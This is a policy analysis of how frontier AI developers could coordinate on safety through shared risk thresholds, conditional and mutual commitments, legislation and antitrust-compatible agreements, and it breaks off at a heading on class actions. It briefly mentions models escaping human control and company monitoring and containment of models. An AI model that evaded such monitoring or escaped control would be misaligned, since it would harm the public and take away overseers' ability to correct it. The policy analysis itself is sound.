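A company can also set a threshold without deciding what to do once a model crosses it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework was a weak commitment because it required so little assurance, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it thought that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Managing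 frontier AI risk*, from November, describes how the company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and guards against misuse after release.

### What a common line adds

The payoff model shows what developers can gain from sharing a threshold. Suppose the safeguard costs 2 and both developers have models that score 60. The developer with a threshold of 50 uses the safeguard and gets −1, while its rival, with a threshold of 70, doesn't use it and gets 6. If the first developer expects the second to stay at 70, it does better by moving up to 70, and both get 0. If the second is sure the first will stay at 50, it does better by moving down to 50, and both get 7. Each has a reason to match the other, but neither knows which of them will move. With a shared threshold of 50, each expects the other to use the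 safeguard, and both get 7.

A shared threshold also makes a breach visible. If developers agree to require the safeguard at a score of 50, and one of them launches a model that scores 60 and leaves the safeguard out, anyone with the test can point out the breach. If each developer sets its own threshold, the launch may reflect a different policy. A developer can also change its policy. Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, so a rival that planned around one version could not be sure the next would keep the same thresholds.

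OpenAI makes a similar argument from its own experience. InfoCom reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies keep building better models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage.

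Anthropic's conduct also suggests that a company will accept a stricter rule if its rivals have to follow it too. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next one. Amodei proposes a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait is an experiment, though, and Anthropic might lengthen it without a law.

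### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Developers don't know the point at which AI becomes catastrophic. This uncertainty makes it harder for them to agree on a threshold, and it can change the kind of problem they face.

In a simple example, five developers are each deciding whether to release a risky model. A developer gains 2 by releasing its model, but each of the five loses 10 if there is a disaster. If everyone knows that a single release will cause the disaster, no developer wants to release while the others hold back, because it would gain 2 and lose 10. This is an assurance problem, in which confidence that the others will hold back is enough for each developer to do the same.

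Uncertainty about which release will bring disaster can turn an assurance problem into an enforcement problem. Suppose the disaster is equally likely to come with any release from the first to the tenth. Each release then raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which reduces the releasing developer's average payoff by 1. But releasing also gains it 2, so it releases its model whatever the others do. If all five developers do the same, the chance of disaster is 50% and each ends up with an average of −3 (2 − 5), whereas each would get 0 if all held back.

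Better knowledge of where the danger begins can reverse this change. If research showed that the disaster would come with one of the first four releases, each release would raise the chance by 25 percentage points and add 2.5 to the developer's expected loss, which is more than it gains. A developer would then hold back as long as it expected at least one rival to do the same. Publishing such research can therefore make cooperation easier, even though it doesn't commit any developer to holding back.

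Certainty would not guarantee cooperation. In the effort game by Van Huyck and colleagues, players knew exactly how their earnings depended on the lowest effort anyone in the group chose, and large groups still ended up at the lowest level. AI developers are also unlikely to get much certainty. They cannot find out where the danger begins by repeatedly causing disasters, and the risk may rise gradually, with no sharp threshold.

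An agreed threshold can partly replace a known danger point, because every developer knows where the threshold is. But crossing it does not necessarily cause a disaster, so developers can still be tempted to cross it, which they would not be if they knew the danger point. In the example with ten possible points, a developer that breaks the agreement gains 2 and loses an average of 1, so the agreement needs a penalty of more than 1 to hold.

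### Marginal risk

A developer can judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what rivals' existing models already pose, rather than by whether it is safe. Anthropic allows this kind of reasoning when it decides whether to go ahead. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

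This is a serious defence, because developers deciding whether to withhold a model should consider what withholding it would achieve. If five equally capable models will already help an attacker with some task, a sixth adds little, and withholding it would mostly deprive honest users.

The argument is much weaker when each model adds a separate risk. If each of six models has an independent 1% chance a year of escaping human control and causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5.9%. The sixth model adds almost one percentage point to that total, and its developer cannot excuse the added risk by pointing out that the other five are equally dangerous.

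Reasoning about marginal risk can also become circular. Anthropic's definition refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Two developers who would each hold back if the other did might still release their models because each treats the other's as unavoidable. Both releases add to the danger, even if each developer correctly predicts what the other will do. If they face an assurance problem, they could avoid this result by agreeing on a common limit.

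The permitted risk can also rise over time without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available. If five successive models use the whole allowance, the fifth is about 61% riskier than the starting model, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. The next table shows the permitted risk as a multiple of the starting level.

| Allowed increase per release | After 5 releases | After 10 releases | After 20 releases |
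|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.28 | 1.63 | 2.65 |
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 |
| 20% | 2.49 | 6.19 | 38.3 |

If a rule lets each new model exceed the current level of risk by a set allowance, each release raises the limit for the next, and nothing in the rule lowers it again. The permitted risk rises faster when more companies take part. With an allowance of 10%, four developers that each release two models a year could more than double the permitted risk in twelve months.

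Optimism can have the same effect even if the rule allows no increase in risk. Suppose every developer underestimates the risk of its own new model by 10% but correctly judges the models already on sale. Each release can then be 11% riskier than the last while appearing no riskier, and five such releases raise the risk by 69%. Williams and Freund warn that a company allowed to proceed when its marginal risk is small has an incentive to argue that it is small, even when it isn't.

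Developers could stop the accepted level of risk from rising with each release by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline. If the limit were 10% above the risk of the riskiest model available on a given date, the twentieth release would face the same limit as the first. But a developer would then have to hold back a model that exceeded the limit even if a rival had already released a riskier one. It might not agree to that unless its rivals had accepted the same limit.

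Anthropic relies on disclosure and closer oversight. If it concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, but partly justifies going ahead because its own contribution to that risk (its marginal risk) is small, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how this affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second oversight body, must approve the risk report. These disclosures let readers see that Anthropic considers the overall risk high, which a statement about marginal risk alone could hide. The rules make it easier to notice when developers keep accepting more risk because their competitors do, but they do not set a limit on that risk.

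### Laws and proposals for a common line

Governments have made more progress on common reporting than on common thresholds. Williams and Freund write that California's SB-53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to write Safety and Security Reports. The code spells out what the relevant parts of the AI Act require. Regular reports in a similar form make developers easier to compare, even if the developers draw different conclusions from the risks they describe.

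Developers can share a legal definition of a term and still make their voluntary decisions by different standards. Anthropic notes that laws such as SB 53 may define "catastrophic risk" or similar terms with specific thresholds, but its own policy uses the term in its ordinary sense, and it addresses the legal requirements in separate documents.

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed something closer to a common line. Under Amodei's fifth principle for legislation, regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, as La Nación reports. He had earlier suggested checkpoints, at which a developer would have to show that its model had specific safety properties before continuing, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

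OpenAI's proposal, published a few hours after Amodei's, has the same basic structure. Before its models passed each set level of capability, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. InfoCom reports that the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve. But OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. Amodei's plan would give someone outside the company the power to refuse permission.

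Agreement between the two companies would not settle where the risk threshold should be. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a pause or ban is neither feasible nor desirable. Better tests would not resolve this dispute, because it is partly about how much risk the public should have to accept. OpenAI says society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

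### A common line in the wrong place

If every developer adopts the same threshold and it turns out to be wrong, all of them make the same mistake. For example, an early version of Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, just over a year after publishing its first policy, Anthropic decided that the abilities it had specified did not justify those safeguards. If the whole industry had adopted the original threshold, every developer could have been paying for safeguards that Anthropic no longer thought necessary.

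The threshold for automated research has been even less stable. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and merged the two parts in February 2026. It then revised the definition in April and July, and admits the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Williams and Freund think safety frameworks must keep changing as capabilities and risks grow, and warn against settling too early on one approach.

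A threshold that is too lax could do more damage than one that is too strict. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of setting a dangerously lax threshold. If five developers choose independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one sets the threshold too lax (1 − 0.8⁵), but only a 0.03% chance that all five do. If they adopt one common threshold, chosen no more carefully, there is a 20% chance that it is too lax for all five.

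The safer arrangement depends on the danger. If a single careless developer can cause a global disaster, the common threshold is better because it reduces the chance of a dangerous mistake from 67% to 20%. If the harm is smaller and people can recover from it, separate thresholds have an advantage because developers with stricter rules avoid some of the harm and the others can learn from the comparison. Early uniformity is therefore harder to justify for ordinary product failures than for a weapon that could cause a pandemic.

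A common minimum avoids part of the problem, since any developer can still choose a stricter threshold. Developers can also agree to revise the minimum as they learn more, and OpenAI wants its proposed limits to change as confidence in safety techniques grows. But each revision lets companies argue for a weaker rule just as their own models approach the threshold. Anthropic prefers a strong argument to a fixed list of safeguards, but the more a standard leaves to judgement, the harder it is for a rival to tell whether a developer has broken it.

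## Mutual commitments and promises that depend on rivals

Developers that agree on a threshold still have to trust one another to act when a model crosses it. How much they can trust one another depends on the kind of promise each has made.

Suppose a developer says it will hold back any model that fails a certain audit. If it attaches no conditions, the promise is unconditional, and the developer must keep it even if a rival releases a model that failed the same audit. If it says it will hold back only while its rivals do the same, or only while it is ahead of them, it has made a competitor-contingent commitment. In either case, its rivals have promised nothing. In a mutual commitment, developers exchange promises, so each can object if another breaks its word. A legal duty applies to developers whether or not they have promised anything, and a court or regulator can enforce it.

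In the payoff model with a safeguard cost of 6, a developer that keeps an unconditional promise loses 5 whenever its rival skips the safeguard. A conditional promise lets the developer skip it too and get 0 instead. Companies are therefore more likely to make and keep conditional promises, but these promises also let them drop the safeguard just when a rival is already being careless.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

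Anthropic called its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it lacked them. Williams and Freund explain that the policy always had an escape clause, although the promise looked unconditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it.

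The clause in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then press the US government to act. Anthropic put this clause in a footnote, and many people believed that the promise to pause was binding. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

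Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for rewriting the policy that February. First, its tests had not produced clear results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and uncertain evidence was unlikely to change their minds. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

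In the new policy, Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers and security controls. But it now recommends, rather than promises, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

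Like a published tool, a mutual commitment could lower the cost of safety, in this case by reducing what developers spend on that security. Anthropic recommends that each developer defend against the strongest attackers outside any credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another, so each new member would leave the others with one fewer potential attacker.

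The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic knows little about its rivals. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lacked similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Without good evidence either way, Anthropic would have kept the strong safeguards under the old policy, but it has no duty to introduce them under the new one.

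### What Anthropic must know about its rivals

Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The table describes version 3.4, from July 2026.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
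| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

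Anthropic can know that it is in the lead only if it is confident about work that its rivals keep secret. Its promise to wait also lasts only as long as its lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead and needs five months to make its safety case, it has promised to wait for only the first three.

Anthropic needs evidence about every competitor to know that they all have strong safety measures. If there were four, and Anthropic wanted to be 90% sure that all of them had such measures, it would have to be about 97% sure about each, assuming that they act independently. A single rival that refuses outside checks could prevent the condition from being met.

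Evidence about a better safeguard is easier to get because it concerns only one competitor, which can supply it through a unilateral release. If OpenAI published a better classifier with its test results and running costs, Anthropic could judge how well it worked and what it would cost to adopt. Anthropic would then have to make a significant effort to match it, but could launch its next model before succeeding.

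None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless rival, because Anthropic would not be in the lead and not all its competitors would be safe. The temptation to skip safeguards is probably greatest in such a race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that Appendix A does not cover, but this gives a rival little to rely on.

Rivals that copied these commitments could also end up without strong safeguards. Suppose two developers are level, and each promises strong safeguards once it has evidence that the other has them. They keep their promises if both have the safeguards, but also if neither does, so each can wait indefinitely for the other to go first.

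### The dispute over the rewrite

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite, compared companies' early safety commitments to a minimum viable product, a basic first version that a company releases to find and fix its faults. He expected these commitments to be vague and poorly justified at first, and thought critics should focus on how often companies revised them and whether they settled the open questions.

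Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of the policy, and he wishes the original had not given such a strong impression of promising one. He thinks meeting the strictest security requirements could have meant pausing for years. He also doubts that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the payoff model, a company whose safety cost is above b + e does not want restraint even if everyone else accepts it, so no conditional promise will persuade it. Karnofsky sees Appendix A as a way to signal intentions, and thinks solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism.

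Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have persuaded others to act. They do not expect the same effect from a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies a launch anyway. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

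They still prefer the rewrite, which is open about what Anthropic would not do, to keeping the promise. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had used the escape clause instead, it would have had a reason to play down the risk.

OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, both later in 2026, show that a developer can hold back on its own for weeks, but Karnofsky had years in mind. Rivals also cannot count on such restraint to last. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

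### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause similar to Anthropic's old one. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

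In the 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends some safeguards for the whole industry because they do society much less good if only some developers use them. It adds that its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Rivals can check OpenAI's condition most easily, because releases are public. Anthropic's conditions depend partly on its rivals' unreleased models. Google doesn't specify how many other developers have to act, so a rival that adopts a safeguard can't tell whether Google will then adopt it too.

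These clauses can also interact. If a fourth company released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, OpenAI could relax its requirements somewhat. Google might take that as evidence that others were not adopting similar measures, and Anthropic could no longer be confident that all its competitors were safe. One careless release could then weaken several companies' safeguards without any of them breaking a promise. A mutual commitment could prevent this by stating what each signatory must still do if an outsider behaves badly.

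### When "safe as long as you are" holds

Developers that face each other repeatedly can sometimes solve enforcement problems with a conditional promise. In the payoff model with a cost of 6, each developer gets 3 per round if both use the safeguard, and a developer that skips it alone gets 6. Suppose each promises to use the safeguard as long as the other does, and to stop using it permanently after a breach. A developer that breaks the promise gets 6 once and then 0 in every later round.

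Let δ be the weight a developer gives the next round compared with the current one. Keeping the promise is then worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

and breaking it is worth 6. The promise holds if 3 / (1 − δ) is at least 6, which means that δ must be at least 0.5. In other words, each developer must care at least half as much about the next round as about this one.

The threat behind the promise is believable because, once a rival has stopped using the safeguard, a developer gets −5 by continuing and 0 by stopping. But if the developer carries out the threat, the public loses both developers' safeguards. The developer could instead threaten to skip the safeguard for two rounds and then start again. This does less damage but also deters less, since the promise holds only if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62.

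The promise weakens when one developer may soon gain a decisive lead, because δ also depends on whether there will be a next round. Suppose a developer would value the next round at 90% of this one, but thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will have won the race by then. Its δ is then 0.45, which is too low for the promise to hold. A decisive lead may also be worth far more than the 6 a developer gets by skipping the safeguard in an ordinary round. If skipping it once would bring a lead worth 30, δ would have to be at least 0.9. Developers are therefore most likely to break such promises as they approach the most powerful systems.

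The promise also weakens when breaches go unseen. Let q be the chance that a rival notices a breach in any one round. A developer that keeps skipping the safeguard gets 6 per round until its rival notices, which is worth 6 / (1 − δ(1 − q)) in total. Comparing this with 3 / (1 − δ) shows that the promise holds only if

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + q)

| Chance of noticing a breach in each round | Smallest δ at which the promise holds |
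|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

Embedded evaluators could help by raising q. Fast reporting would also help by shortening each round, which lasts as long as it takes a rival to notice a breach and respond. A developer that breaks the promise would then profit for less time.

False alarms are also a danger. If there is a 5% chance in each round that one developer wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the chance of this happening within ten rounds is about 40%. Developers that had threatened to stop for good would then lose the arrangement over a misunderstanding. This is a reason to prefer the milder threat, and to write standards clear enough that both sides agree on what counts as a breach.

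### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

A repeated game can keep two developers careful if they already are, but it doesn't get them to start being careful. If each is waiting for the other to go first, an assurance contract could help. Each party signs separately, and the contract binds nobody until enough have signed. Crowdfunding sites use the same principle when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

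Suppose a contract takes effect only if both developers in the payoff model sign it. A developer that signs alone owes nothing, so it gets 0, as it would without the contract. If both sign and comply, each gets 7 if the cost is 2, or 3 if the cost is 6. Neither needs any confidence that the other will sign, because signing cannot leave it worse off.

Whether the contract needs a penalty depends on the cost. At a cost of 2, neither developer gains by breaking the contract while the other keeps it, so the signatures may be enough. At a cost of 6, a developer that breaks it while the other keeps it gets 6 instead of 3, so the penalty must be more than 3. If an auditor would catch only half of all breaches, the penalty must be more than 6.

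Deciding how many signatures to require is harder when there are more developers. If all five developers in an industry have to sign, any one of them can block the contract. If four are enough, each may hope that the other four sign, so that it benefits from their restraint without accepting any itself.

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases shows how much power a threshold can give one party. It could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including developed countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify it, the protocol could not reach that share without Russia, which ratified in 2004.

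Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles an assurance contract, but the competitors have no document to sign and no shared date on which their duties begin. The writer Scott Alexander wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, supports this request, which could be a first step towards such a contract. If several chief executives said yes, they would know that a contract was worth drafting. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if all relevant parties joined, in which case getting more developers to sign would not help.

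A narrower contract might have a better chance. Anthropic could offer to extend its wait before using a new model for research from 14 days to 60 once OpenAI, Google and xAI had signed the same promise, if competition law allowed such an agreement. Anthropic would lose nothing by making the offer if the others refused.

### What companies agreed to in 2026

A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Amodei's September plan uses the same phrase. Such a letter can show that its signers would welcome a slower pace, but it becomes a mutual commitment only if they also state what each will do and when.

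Amodei's plan has three steps, and a company can take only the first, embedding evaluators, by itself. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would make a mutual commitment to common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. He expects some forms of this commitment to be legally difficult without government support. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

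The other companies supported the plan but committed to much less. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Altman's pledge matched only the first step, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Amodei without naming a policy. On the third step, Amodei welcomes the White House's moves towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it wouldn't oblige either country to slow down.

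On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent evaluator to assess them, and appoint a board committee to oversee the other three commitments.

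The accord comes closer to a mutual commitment than anything in the companies' own policies, because six rivals accepted the same list on the same day. But none of the four commitments depends on what the other companies do, and the companies did not agree on a threshold or a penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that they also have no common auditor or single testing method. A company could meet all four commitments without delaying a model or learning whether its rivals' controls are as good as its own.

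The signatories agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, which could eventually fill some of these gaps. They also wrote that it may make sense to turn the four commitments into law.

### The turn to legislation

Williams and Freund argued in March 2026 that if collective action was really the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Anthropic did so in June, having until then mostly supported laws that required companies to disclose information. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei decided that disclosure was no longer enough after seeing what the Claude Mythos Preview model could do in cybersecurity. He called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

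Anthropic then gave members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer and report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill specifies to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and the department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

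In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
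- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model with unacceptable risks.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

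Diario TI reports that Amodei would exempt safety work from the waiting period and have a qualified agency set the capability levels. He gives no figures for these levels. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public.

A company that waits 60 days alone gives its rivals 60 days to catch up or pull ahead. If a law makes them all wait, each loses much less by waiting, and they don't have to trust one another's intentions as they would with a conditional promise. They still have to trust the regulator to catch violations. A rival outside the law's reach would not have to wait, which is one reason Amodei also wants stricter controls on exports of AI chips to China.

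Amodei and Anthropic seem to want slightly different things from a federal law. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In the later essay, Amodei said federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state rules on frontier AI only in the narrowest cases. He also supports independent audits, but doubts they will matter much unless someone works out what happens to a company that does badly in one.

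Congress had not passed any of these ideas by the beginning of December 2026. The most developed bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size. The original bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

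*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Her version would override only weaker state laws, and would require disclosures and audits when a developer uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

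Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that their Senate leaders plan to make AI a priority, and that Republican Senator Ted Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. But Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

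Some states already impose duties that do not depend on what a developer's rivals do. Tam's *United States* lists California's law, which has required large developers to report critical incidents and publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its law, but only from 2028.

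## What competition law lets rivals agree on

A developer can publish a safety tool on its own, but it needs its rivals' agreement to make a mutual commitment, adopt a safeguard on the same date as they do, or set a common risk threshold. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Even giving each other assurance can create a legal problem if companies do it by sharing their spending and planned launch dates.

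The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court can infer an agreement from what the parties say and do, even if they sign nothing. But Section 1 does not apply to a company that acts alone, so a developer does not break it by giving away a tool or delaying its own model.

Price-fixing has the same structure as an enforcement problem, because each seller gains by undercutting the others, though all would earn more if none did. Competition law is meant to keep sellers in this prisoner's dilemma because their customers benefit. Like price-fixing, a safety agreement would get companies out of a prisoner's dilemma, but its purpose would be to protect the public rather than to raise prices.

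### Agreements that courts ban and agreements they weigh

Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or limit output. Lawyers call these illegal per se. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that even a compelling safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement once a court puts it in this category.

Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason". They look at what the agreement restricts and why the companies made it, then weigh its benefits for competition against its harms.

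Safety may not count as one of those benefits. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an engineers' society that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. An unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent agencies and courts from weighing lost competition against other benefits. AI companies would then have to show that their agreement improved competition, perhaps by giving customers products they could trust and compare, and not just that it made a disaster less likely.

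### Four kinds of agreement

The next table ranks four kinds of agreement by their probable legal risk. A court would look at the details of each one.

| Agreement between rivals | Example | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging technical threat data | Warning one another about a new jailbreak | Low |
| Common test methods | Running the same audit and reporting it in the same format | Fairly low, unless the test shuts out competitors |
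| Common release thresholds | Holding back any model that scores above 60 until it has a safeguard | Substantial and hard to predict |
| Limits on the pace of development | Waiting 60 days before using a new model for research | High |

A warning about a jailbreak helps a rival defend its product without revealing anything about prices or plans. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, the same is true of incident reports and defensive techniques, and American enforcers also seem to accept joint testing.

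A common test becomes riskier if companies can use it to keep others out of the market. One of the Chamber's experts warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. If customers come to expect a $10 million audit, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.02% of it on the audit, while a company with $50 million would spend 20%.

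A common release threshold carries more legal risk because it determines when a product may go on sale. Developers could reduce that risk by agreeing only on how to measure a danger and letting each company decide how to respond, but they would lose much of the benefit of a shared threshold.

Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat an agreement on pace as a limit on output, which might make it illegal per se. The companies could reply that a 60-day wait before using a model for research does not limit how many subscriptions they sell, but the wait would delay the better models that subscribers hope to get. The firm says a court would treat companies much more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

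Companies that share information through an outsider may still face claims under competition law. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit claiming that casino hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates through shared software. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the court relied on claims that the hotels gave the software current, non-public data and knew their competitors did the same. In 2025, another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas.

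An embedded evaluator that privately told each developer about the others' launch plans could raise similar concerns. Publishing a few facts about safeguards, such as whether a company screens every conversation, would probably be much safer legally.

### What existing protections cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies that carry out research together, though Holland & Knight calls the protection partial. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government in time, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only the actual loss, instead of the three times the loss normally awarded in antitrust cases. Two developers could build a better jailbreak detector together under the Act. But its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, so it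 offers little help to companies that want to agree to slow down.

In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce competition law, said that companies were unlikely to get into trouble for exchanging technical information about threats or defences. This included the signatures that identify an attack. A developer could reasonably expect similar treatment if it warned rivals about a method for stealing models. Mondaq points out that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development.

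Companies can also ask the Justice Department about a specific plan through its business-review procedure. They describe the plan, and the department states in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge it. This would suit a common threshold, where much depends on the details. But the department can change its mind, and the letter does not stop a customer from suing. A court may find the agencies' views persuasive but does not have to follow them.

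### The class action

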